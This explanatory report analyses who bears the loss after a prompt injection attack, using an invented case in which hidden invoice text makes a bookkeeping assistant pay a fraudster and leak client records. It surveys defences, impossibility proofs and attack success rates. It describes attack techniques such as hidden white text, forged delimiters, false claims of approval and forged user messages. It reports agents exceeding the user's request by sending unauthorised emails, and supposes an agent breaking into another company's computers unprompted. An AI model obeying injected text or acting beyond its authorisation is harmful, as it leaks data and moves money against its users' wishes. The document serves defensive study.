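# Dividing liability between AI developers and deployers after a prompt injection attack

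## Prompt injection, the parties involved and the example used throughout

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on an AI model. The attacker places instructions in text, images or files that the model processes, so that it acts against the wishes of its user or operator. A successful attack can send confidential files to a stranger or money to a thief. The attacker has often disappeared by the time anyone notices, so the dispute over who bears the loss is mainly between the company that supplied the model and the organisation that deployed it.

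### Models, prompts, tools and agents

A model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data to turn an input into an output, most often text into text. The input, called the prompt, includes what the user types, the standing instructions that a company writes in advance, and any document that the software adds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system, which combines one or more models with other components. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system because it joins several models to a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. The model and the system often come from different companies, as when one firm designs a customer service chatbot that runs on another firm's model.

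A model by itself only produces output. A tool is a function that the surrounding software runs when the model's output calls for it, such as searching a mailbox, reading a file, sending a message or paying a bill. The software adds the tool's result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating these steps until the task is complete. An agent is an AI system that uses tools in this way. The same model can be used in a chat window, where a mistake usually leads only to a bad answer, or in an agent with access to a company's bank account, where it could lead to a wrong payment.

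### From a translation trick to a hijacked assistant

According to Wikipedia, Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the flaw to OpenAI in May 2022 and called it "command injection". The name "prompt injection" dates from that September, after Riley Goodside published experiments with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a text from English into French. The text contained an order to ignore the request and write "Haha pwned!!", and GPT-3 did so, even after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks.

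The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). In SQL injection, a careless website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types as a username, so a visitor who types part of a command can make the database delete its records. Programmers prevent this by passing the command and the data separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, because of how current models process text.

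Goodside typed the hostile text straight into the prompt, which is direct injection. In indirect prompt injection, the hostile text is in third-party content that the system reads during a task. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications they built themselves. They found that text on a web page could steer Bing Chat's browser sidebar even when the text was invisible to a human visitor. They also described a personal assistant that reads email, has access to private data and can send messages.

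An attacker might target such an assistant by sending an employee an email that contains an ordinary question and, below it, an instruction in white text on a white background to find the latest contract and send it to an outside address. The employee sees only the question and asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The application fetches the messages and puts their full text, including the hidden instruction, into the prompt. The model then calls the file search. The application runs the search and adds the contract to the prompt, and the model calls the email tool with the attacker's address. The application sends the message, and the employee then gets a normal summary.

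The model treated a stranger's text as an order, and it could act on that order only because somebody had connected it to the files and the email tool. Most of the argument about liability starts from these two facts.

The danger extends beyond demonstrations on early chatbots. *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a law firm's client alert by Bush and Gray, describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A single malicious email could make Copilot send out data from a company's file stores and Teams messages without any user clicking on anything.

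Sahar Abdelnabi, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, now disputes whether "instructions" is the right word in the definition. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent should act on the email if the approval is real, but the same words are an attack if it is false, even though they contain no suspicious command. The researchers built 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause, where one version claimed an authority that the other lacked. Two detectors made by Meta did about as well as guessing at telling the versions apart.

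False statements may well be more common than hidden commands in some settings. Bush and Gray cite a study of nearly 200,000 résumés, about 1% of which contained hidden injections. More than 90% of those injections were invented skills or jobs and contained no instructions to the screening software. False statements also make fault harder to assign, because a human clerk might have believed them too. Hidden commands are the simpler case, and they count as prompt injection on either view.

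### Jailbreaks, stolen credentials and agents that go wrong unaided

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model's own safeguards, for example to obtain instructions for building a weapon. Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, complained that people kept confusing the two terms. His test, as quoted in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, is that there is no prompt injection unless an application joins trusted text from its builder to untrusted text from somebody else. The techniques can overlap, because an attacker may put a jailbreak inside the injected text. For liability, the important difference is that the user is the wrongdoer in a jailbreak but is normally innocent in an indirect injection.

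An attacker with stolen credentials does not need to deceive a model. In August 2025 an attacker used stolen access tokens, which let one program connect to another, to reach customer data at more than 700 organisations. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent from Salesloft. Bush and Gray point out that the attacker never manipulated Drift's model, so a more resistant model would not have prevented the breach.

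The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 is easier to misclassify, because an internal AI tool played a part in it. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) relays Binance's own account. In June an engineer on the exchange's wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned what he and his colleagues did. In September a fake recruiter persuaded another engineer to download a coding assignment that contained malware. On October 20 the attacker used the second engineer's computer to reach an internal AI tool, then used that tool to compromise the machines of two wallet engineers, including the one from the June incident. Nine days later the attacker logged on to one of those machines, used credentials stolen from the other, and ran the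 script that drained the wallets.

Nobody in this account plants text for a model to read. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* quotes Ori Segal, a security executive who thinks the only novelty was the use of the victim's own AI. The poisoned software, fake recruiter, reused credentials and over-broad permission were all familiar, and Segal said that "none of it required a model". It is less clear exactly what the attacker did with the AI tool. An injection at that step is conceivable, but nothing in these accounts points to one, and an investigator would need evidence of hostile text before treating the theft as prompt injection.

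An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. Suppose a developer gives its own agent a security exercise, and the agent breaks into another company's computers to look for the answers, although nobody told it to and nobody planted any text. Unlike a developer whose agent was subject to a prompt injection, this developer cannot point to an outside criminal whose deliberate act came between its own conduct and the damage.

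### The bookkeeping case

The following example is invented. A bookkeeping firm keeps the accounts and pays the bills of several small businesses. It uses an AI assistant that it built on a developer's model. The assistant reads suppliers' emails and client ledgers, sends email and makes payments.

An employee tells the assistant to process the new invoices. One invoice contains hidden text instructing the model to pay $300,000 to a fraudster's account and email client records to an outside address. The assistant does both without an employee checking either action first. The $300,000 is clients' money, and the leaked records cost the clients another $200,000, bringing their total loss to $500,000. The clients did not choose the model or decide what the assistant could access.

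| Party | Role | In the bookkeeping case |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Writes the hostile text and gets it in front of the model | The fraudster |
| Developer | Trains and supplies the AI model | The company whose model the assistant uses |
| Application builder | Turns the model into a product by adding tools, instructions and an interface | The bookkeeping firm |
| Tool supplier | Provides a service that the agent can call | The companies behind the email and payment services |
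| Deployer | Puts the system to use and decides what data and tools it may reach | The bookkeeping firm |
| User | Gives the system its task | The firm's employee |
| Victim | Suffers the loss | The firm's clients |

One company can hold several of these roles, as the bookkeeping firm does. If the firm had bought a finished assistant, the seller would be the application builder, and there would be one more company to seek compensation from. The terms also vary between documents. Bengio and colleagues use "downstream AI developer" for a company that builds on another company's model, so it helps to check which company a document means by "developer".

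### Why the attacker seldom pays

The fraudster should repay the whole $500,000, but can be hard to find and may have very little that a court could seize. An indirect injection can be carried out from anywhere, without an account on the victim's system. Greshake and colleagues note that it also takes less technical skill and costs less than earlier kinds of attack on AI models.

The Binance theft was not a prompt injection, but it suggests that even a large company that reacts within hours may recover only part of what was stolen. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group and North Korea denied it, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, puts the assets frozen or intercepted by November 3 at around $2.85 billion, about 45% of what the thieves took. Binance has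 promised to cover its customers' losses itself, a promise that a bookkeeping firm may not be able to make.

In the clearest exceptions, the victim already knew who the attacker was. In May 2026 a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers R$84,000, or about $16,500, for hiding white text in a petition. The text directed the court's AI tool to contest the petition only superficially. The court imposed the fine even though the tool had detected and blocked the attack. In the United States the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued Doximity, alleging that it had used direct injection to extract trade secrets. OpenEvidence later dropped the trade secret claim and recast the case around unauthorised access, and the dispute is now in mediation, Bush and Gray report. A court can reach a lawyer who files a petition or a company with a registered office, but the sender of a false invoice has taken care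 not to be traceable. In practice, the clients will therefore pursue the firm and the developer.

### The legal terms

Liability is a legal obligation to compensate someone for a loss. The details differ between countries, but a few terms recur in most arguments about who is liable.

- **Negligence** is liability for harm that a party causes by failing to take reasonable care.
- **Strict liability** does not depend on proof of carelessness.
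- **Residual risk** is the risk that remains after everyone has taken reasonable precautions.
- **Joint and several liability** lets the victim recover the whole loss from any one of the parties liable.
- **Contribution** is a claim by a party that has paid the victim to recover a share from another party liable for the same loss.
- **The least-cost avoider** is the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply, and an influential economic argument would put the loss there to encourage prevention.

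The clients want to know who owes them $500,000. If both the firm and the developer are liable, how much each should bear in the end is a separate question, and the clients may not care about the answer so long as one of the two can pay.

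## Can prompt injection be fully prevented inside the model?

If the clients sue the developer for their $500,000, the developer will probably reply that nobody knows how to make a language model immune to prompt injection. That is true of the models now in use, because of how they receive input. But the developer may still have been able to do something about the fraudster's invoice, and the clients' claim concerns only that invoice.

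### Everything arrives in one sequence

Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the employee asks the assistant to process the new invoices, the application joins the firm's standing instructions, the employee's request and the text of the invoices into one long sequence of tokens. The model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which is the same whether the firm or a fraudster wrote the token. In each layer of the model, a step called attention updates every token's numbers by mixing in numbers from the tokens before it, with weights that depend on the tokens' content. The model uses the numbers at the end of the sequence to calculate a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

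The model makes a payment by generating tokens that name the payment tool, an amount and an account. Application builders usually mark where the employee's words end and an invoice begins, but those marks are also tokens in the sequence. A sentence in the invoice changes the probability of a payment through the same arithmetic as a sentence from the employee.

The fix for SQL injection works because a database can keep commands separate from data. In a parameterised query, the programmer sends a command with a gap in it, such as "find the customer whose name is ___", and the database interprets the command before it receives the visitor's text. The text then fills the gap as a value. If a visitor types an order to delete all records, the database only searches for a customer with that text as their name, however the order is worded.

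In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C warns that comparing the two attacks misleads people who know web security, because they expect a similar fix. A model predicts the next token without separating instructions from data, so he thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection. He prefers to treat the model as a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that an outsider tricks into using it on the outsider's behalf. He calls language models "inherently confusable", unlike ordinary confused deputies, which programmers can repair.

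He therefore advises organisations to plan for residual risk, distrust any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection, and consider not using a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He writes as a technical director, hedges his argument carefully, and offers no proof.

### How far the impossibility proofs go

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) imagine someone who sees only the model's internal numbers for a piece of text and must guess whether it came from a trusted source, when both answers are equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the distributions of these numbers differ between trusted and untrusted text, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. Raw embeddings must overlap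 because system instructions and users' messages share a vocabulary. For the deeper layers, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and support the assumption with measurements on a small Llama model.

The other half of the proof concerns training. An attacker can reword or encode the same content in endless ways, but training covers only a finite number of them, so good behaviour on the training examples cannot guarantee good behaviour on the rest. Pant and colleagues conclude that no defence working entirely inside such a model can guarantee that rewording alone will never change what the model authorises.

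The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that every model will fall to some particular attack. When Pant and colleagues tried five injection techniques on two small models, both models refused the harmful request every time, and only the length and phrasing of the answers changed. The theorem also doesn't cover systems in which a separate program decides whether to allow a payment. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) similarly says that an attacker can in principle forge whatever a model has learned to use as a sign of authority, but that the separation may still hold in practice.

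In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) proved a narrower result about wrappers, which are programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it, and checked the proof with the software Lean. Suppose a wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites. If the possible prompts form one connected space, the wrapper must also leave unchanged some prompts on the border between safe and unsafe, so it cannot make every output safe. Under further conditions, some clearly unsafe prompts also get through. The result does not cover safety training, changes to the model's architecture, output filters, hard blocklists or human review. A developer accused of carelessness would mostly be accused of neglecting these measures.

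### Attempts to restore the boundary

The simplest defence is to put delimiters around the invoice and tell the model that everything between them is data. An attacker can type the closing delimiter inside the invoice so that the text after it appears to be outside the data. The application can strip out forged delimiters, but the model may still follow instructions placed between the genuine ones.

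Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether a model identifies the role of a text by its tags or its style. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, and trained them on identical passages inside different role tags so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. In a conversation about gardening, the probes gave the model's private reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all the tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation wrongly tagged as the user's words, so the text's style had outweighed its tags. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with this role confusion, from 2% where the probes found the least to 70% where they found the most.

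Delimiters still help somewhat. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, tested them on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Delimiters cut the success rate of injections from 32.5% to 11.7% on one set of test examples, but only from 24.1% to 22.4% on another. Framing the data with random strings, which are meant to be harder to forge, raised the rate on a third set from 17.2% to 26.6%. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) seems right to class delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

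Developers can also train the model to rank instructions by source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared existing models to a computer that runs every program with full administrator rights, and proposed training them to follow the more privileged source when instructions conflict. A later method, SecAlign, uses pairs of answers to train the model to prefer the one that follows the user over the one that follows an injected instruction.

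How well such training works depends heavily on the attacker. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model already trained to rank instructions. A standard set of fixed attacks never succeeded against it. The researchers then ran an adaptive attack, in which they trained another model by trial and error to write injections. One attacker trained this way succeeded on 97% of 100 new goals against GPT-OSS-20B, and on 85% after SecAlign training.

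SecAlign training had side effects too. A SecAlign version of the larger Llama 3.3 70B often answered a worked example in the prompt instead of the question, and its score on one arithmetic test with a single worked example fell from 93.7% to 2.0%. Shilov and colleagues think more varied training data might fix this. Until it does, a developer has a legitimate reason not to adopt SecAlign everywhere.

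The most ambitious approach changes the model itself, so that each token carries a mark of its source that the attacker cannot type. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, so the word "pay" is represented by different numbers in the firm's instructions than in an invoice. The application labels text as instructions or data by its origin, for example by treating the contents of all emails as data. After ordinary training that included no examples of attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of test cases and from 45% to 36% on another.

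Those tests used small models and single exchanges. When Shilov and colleagues tried ASIDE in agents, the models mostly lost the ability to call tools. They completed 10% of the tasks on one benchmark and almost none on three others. A bookkeeping assistant with the same problem would be safe from the fraudster mainly because it could not make any payments, including legitimate ones.

Zhang and colleagues build the label into the attention step instead. Their model learns a penalty that reduces the influence of external text on what it writes next. The success rate of one attack by someone with full access to the model's weights fell from 50.71% to 1.44%. When the researchers kept the labels but switched off the penalty, injections succeeded in 72% of cases on their main test set, so a label achieves little unless something in the model enforces it. The penalty applies to all text labeled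 external, whether or not it is malicious. This is a drawback for invoices, because the assistant has to get the amount and the account number from them.

Shilov and colleagues' own design is more selective. A model has many attention units, called heads, that work in parallel, and this design learns how much weight each head should give untrusted text. Some heads can then extract the contents of an invoice while those more involved in following instructions mostly ignore it. The attacker that had succeeded on 97% of goals against GPT-OSS-20B now succeeded on 10%. Attackers with full access to the model's weights could still reach a 50% success rate, but they needed about three times as much computing power as before.

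| Defence | What it guarantees | What it only makes likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiters | Nothing about the model's behaviour | The model treats the marked text as data |
| Training to rank sources | Nothing about wordings outside the training examples | The model follows the more trusted source when instructions conflict |
| Source labels in the architecture | The attacker's text cannot change its own label, provided the application labelled it correctly | The model does not act on instructions in text with that label |

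Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an early case of exactly the separation that their theorem requires, which seems too generous. The theorem does not cover ASIDE, because its label cannot be forged, but the model still learns how to use the label from training, and attack success rates against ASIDE stayed well above zero. Completely blocking attention to the invoice would guarantee protection, but the assistant would then be unable to read invoices.

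Even perfect separation of instructions from data would leave part of the problem unsolved. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that useful agents must sometimes follow instructions they find in data, for example when they learn from a web page how to use a service. False data can also do damage without any instruction, by supplying a wrong value to a tool, as when an invoice lists a fraudster's account number as the supplier's.

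### When a false claim looks like a true one

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their argument on this second difficulty. They borrow contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by whether it fits the norms of its setting. The theory considers the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the type of information, and the authority under which it moves. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five factors to an agent's actions. For any action a policy blocks, an attacker can invent a sender or an approval that would make the action proper if it were real, but a defender who refuses to act on such claims will also refuse the honest ones.

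They make the argument informally, then prove a version of it. If a genuine request and an attack look exactly the same to the agent, it will act on either with the same probability *p*. It therefore carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more. For example, an assistant that pays 20% of such requests will pay 20% of the fraudsters and turn away 80% of the honest suppliers.

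Their experiments test how well current defences detect such claims. On 4,200 pairs of false-authority and neutral emails, Meta's two detectors achieved an AUROC of 0.43 and 0.59. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless email, so random guessing scores 0.5. The test somewhat disadvantaged the detectors, because Meta built them to spot suspicious wording and they received only the email, without the user's instructions. Still, the result shows that a deployer who relies on such a detector has little or no protection against false claims of approval.

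The researchers then gave the emails to Llama 3.3 70B and its SecAlign version, each with a tool for sending email. In some cases the user had asked only for a summary or a similar reading task, so the model should send nothing, and in others the user had authorised replies.

| Share of cases in which the model sent an email | Reading task, neutral email | Reading task, false authority | Replies authorised, neutral email | Replies authorised, false authority |
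|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign version | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The false claim made surprisingly little difference, raising the rate of unauthorised sending by about four percentage points in the ordinary model and three in the SecAlign version. Most of the failure occurred even with the neutral emails, because the limits of the user's request did little to constrain the models.

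SecAlign made matters worse, but this may be a defect of one training method rather than an effect of safety training in general. In a different set-up, Shilov and colleagues found that the same SecAlign model called tools in about 30% of runs in which the user wanted only an email summary, often with invented recipients. They suspect that the standing instructions about tools make the model more likely to use them.

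The adaptive attack is stronger evidence for the argument. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took 150 of the scenarios and had one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails to deceive another, revising them after each failure. The original emails had worked in only one of these scenarios (0.67%). The revised ones worked in 96.7%, most often by including a forged earlier message from the user. The attacker could make up to 45 attempts at each scenario, but its first email was enough in 61.4% of cases. The same emails, without further revision, worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

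The set-up favoured the attacker in two ways. The attacking model had a copy of the target's standing instructions, and those instructions required the target to send emails without checking with the user, even though checking is the simplest way to expose a message forged in the user's name.

The theorem has the same limitation. It applies only where the agent cannot tell an honest case from a false one, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it does not prove that every deployment contains such a pair. A trustworthy check of the claim removes the ambiguity. If the payment software refuses any account that the supplier has not confirmed through another channel, a forged approval in an email cannot release the money, even if the model accepts it. The argument therefore applies most strongly to an agent with broad powers and no way to verify claims, and it does not rule out firm guarantees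 for a system with narrower powers.

Clearer instructions also help. In a test of 100 scenarios with no attacker, an authorised internal request arrived together with an unauthorised request to write to an outsider. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34% of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. Both rates fell to zero when the user had said that external messages needed approval. The older GPT-5.2's rate fell from 65% to 12%. Because nobody was trying to defeat the rule, the test is evidence about carelessness more than about attacks.

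### Whether this attack was preventable

The developer's reply to the clients could mean three things. It could mean that no defence inside the model stops every attack, which is well supported for models of the present design. It could mean that defences make no difference, which is false, because Shilov and colleagues' gates would have stopped roughly nine in ten of the attacks that beat the unprotected model. Or it could mean that nothing the developer might reasonably have done would have stopped this particular invoice. Liability depends on this third claim, which the impossibility results do not establish. Even if every defence fails against some attack, that attack may differ from one defence to the next, and the fraudster's invoice may have been easy to stop.

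The contextual argument is also stronger for the $300,000 loss than for the leaked records. Paying invoices was the assistant's job, and a false invoice can look much like a real one, so the argument has some force for the payment. That force is limited because this fraudster used a hidden command to the model, which an honest supplier has no reason to include. The argument has almost no force for the leaked records. It is hard to imagine a genuine invoice that entitles its sender to other clients' records, so a rule against sending them would have blocked no honest request.

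To show that the attack was unpreventable, the developer would need evidence from tests of the invoice itself. An expert could run the invoice repeatedly against the same version of the model, with and without the defences that existed on the day of the attack. The date matters because Shilov and colleagues published their gates only in October 2026 and tested them on two open models. If the attack succeeds against every defence then available, the developer has a real argument that better training would not have saved the clients' money. The firm would still have to explain why it connected a model with a known residual risk to its clients' bank accounts and let it make payments without a human check.

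## What tests show about how far developers can reduce the risk

No developer can promise that a model will ignore every prompt injection, but some models ignore far more of them than others. Developers and outside testers attack models thousands of times and publish the attack success rate. The published rate for a single model can be below 0.1% in one test and above 50% in another, so the rate is of little use in a dispute unless both sides know how the testers measured it.

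### How testers arrive at a rate

A test scenario consists of an agent, a task, tools and a harmful result the attacker wants, such as a payment to the wrong account. In each attempt, the tester puts hostile text where the agent will read it, runs the agent and checks whether the harm occurred.

Some tests use fixed attacks, which are written in advance and worded the same way for every model. Fixed attacks make models easy to compare, but real attackers can change wording that fails, and only adaptive attacks account for this. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tuned their attacks to 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

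The attack success rate depends just as much on whether testers count attempts or scenarios. Suppose a tester makes 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and exactly one attempt succeeds in each scenario. The success rate is 0.5% per attempt and 100% per scenario. The first figure reflects the risk from a fraudster who sends one invoice and gives up, and the second reflects the risk from one who can keep trying. Some testers publish the chance of at least one success within a set number of attempts, such as 15, which falls between the two.

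Finally, testers can attack the model alone or inside a product with its own safeguards. One common safeguard is a detector that scans incoming text for planted instructions before the model acts on it. Another is a classifier that checks each action before the software carries it out. A company that builds its own assistant, as the bookkeeping firm did, needs to ask which of these safeguards come with the model.

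### Results on fixed attacks

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, describes the company's tests of the new model. It includes results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. Gray Swan created the benchmark with model developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Gray Swan ran public competitions in which people attacked leading models, then selected 1,804 attacks that tended to work on more than one model. The attacks cover 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, calls tools or operates a computer through its screen.

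Single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of succeeding at least once. For Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, the 15-attempt chance was 9.2%. For most of the others, it was between 24% and 53%. On these attacks, choosing a model in that range over Fable 5.1 made an attacker with 15 attempts at least 24 times as likely to succeed.

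Anthropic has an interest in publishing this comparison, but Gray Swan ran the tests, and the conditions do not clearly favour Anthropic. The Claude models had no safeguards specific to prompt injection, while the other companies' models may have had some. Anthropic left out the models that people attacked in the competitions, because Gray Swan's attacks tend to work best on those models.

The 0.1% figure is rounded and based on very few successful attacks. Gray Swan recorded five in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, so five more would have doubled the rate. The figure is also an average across kinds of work with different rates. After 15 attempts, the success rate was 4.1% where the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% where it called tools. The last rate is the most relevant to the bookkeeping assistant, which calls tools to read email and make payments.

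### Results on adaptive attacks

The same card reports much worse results for coding. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, improves its attacks by trial and error, with some human help. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the same scenarios against newer models without further training, making 200 attempts at each scenario. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic's detectors cut the success rate by more than three quarters, to 2.05%, but at least one of the 200 attempts still succeeded in 18 of the 40 scenarios.

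Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same 40 scenarios, the first version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, and the stronger one succeeded in 90.93%. This change is the clearest evidence in the card of how much the results depend on the attacker. Opus 5 had also done better than Fable 5.1 against the first version, but it did worse against the stronger one, which succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1.

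| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attacks | Success without detectors | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed | 0.1% of attempts | Not tested |
| Coding, first Shade attacker | Trained on the test scenarios | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | Trained longer on the same scenarios | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |
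| Computer use, Shade | Trained on the test scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Web browsing | Written against Opus 4.7, then reused | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 of 110 scenarios |

Anthropic describes the stronger coding attacker as a stress test because real attackers usually do not know the exact deployment and may be detected if they keep trying. Both points are fair, but a fraudster can buy access to the same model and practise on a home-made copy of a bookkeeping assistant without alerting anyone. Some of the practised attacks would still fail on the firm's real system, because its instructions and tools would differ from the copy's.

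The coding figures listed under Fable 5.1 partly measure an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system passes a request to Opus 4.8 when a classifier suspects that it involves hacking. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that got a valid answer, and attacks succeeded on 9.77% of those it handled. No attack succeeded on the requests that Fable 5.1 answered, which numbered 369 in the first test and 2,826 in the stronger one. The classifier decided which model got which request, so the two groups may differ in difficulty. The combined rate is still the useful one for a deployer, because a successful attack on the older model does the same damage.

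Resistance to prompt injection in computer use seems to have improved greatly during 2026. In February, according to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model worked through a screen. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, which correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. The September test also had 14 scenarios, so the two tests were probably similar. If they were, the success rate per attempt fell more than 200-fold in seven months, though Gray Swan may have changed the attacker between the tests.

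Detectors help some models much more than others. Against the stronger coding attacker, they cut the rate of successful attacks on Opus 5 by about 80%, from 90.93% to 18.21%. For Claude Sonnet 5 they cut it by only 19%, from 19.47% to 15.76%. Perhaps the attacks good enough to fool Sonnet 5 were often ones the detectors also missed. If so, testers can't estimate how well a whole product is protected by multiplying the model's failure rate by the detector's, and have to attack the two together.

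### One email, a thousand agents

An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes at almost no extra cost. If 1,000 agents at different firms each read it, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of obeying it, the chance that all of them resist is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of at least one success. With the unrounded rate of 0.07%, that chance falls to about 50%.

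It is doubtful that the agents would fail independently, since they may all run the same model and they all receive the same email. If their failures were perfectly correlated, one email in every 1,000 would fool all the agents and the other 999 would fool none. A given email would then have only a 0.1% chance of fooling any agent, but one that succeeded would compromise all 1,000 firms at once. The average number of victims per email is one whether the failures are independent or perfectly correlated.

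Older results suggest that the answer is between these extremes. In an earlier Gray Swan test, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the last two figures would have been about 38% and over 99%. The model must have been weak in some places and strong in others, so repeated attempts often met the same strong defence.

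A low attack success rate therefore means different things to the developer and the deployer. At 0.1%, a single deployer may never see a successful attack, while a developer whose model reads millions of emails should expect some attacks to succeed, perhaps in a cluster. Neither can treat 0.1% as a forecast, because it was measured on attacks that Gray Swan selected for their strength and doesn't account for how many hostile emails the model will receive or how effective future attacks will be.

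### What zero successes can prove

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and in auto mode, software checks each action instead of the user approving it. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, to try 72 scenarios ten times each. The attacks aimed at serious harm such as data theft or financial fraud, and the testers kept the scenarios from Anthropic.

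Even if every attack in a test fails, the true success rate may be above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, or about 3/*n*. For 720 attempts, the bound is about 0.4%.

But ten runs of one scenario are weaker evidence than runs of ten different scenarios, because a model that recognises a trick the first time will probably recognise it again. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the upper bound is about 4%, ten times higher. A bookkeeping firm that receives new kinds of fraud should use this more cautious figure, though even it holds only if the 72 scenarios are a fair sample of future attacks.

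That assumption is doubtful because the attacks had been tuned on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Trajectory Labs did not revise them to defeat the newer models or auto mode. Even with auto mode off, the three newer models resisted nearly all of the attacks. The average success rate was 0.09%, or two successes in 2,160 attempts. With so few successful attacks to prevent, the test can hardly measure how much protection auto mode adds.

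Work by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, is more informative about the safeguard itself. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to find where the classifier failed. Anthropic improved the classifier in response, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic rightly warns that these figures are not miss rates for ordinary traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, but a real attacker would also design attacks that way.

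Trajectory Labs also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time with automatic review of the agent's actions and 19.03% of the time with full access. OpenAI released a new version of the automatic review before Anthropic published the results. Both companies' models used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the protections in the companies' own browser extensions, so the results may not hold for the finished products.

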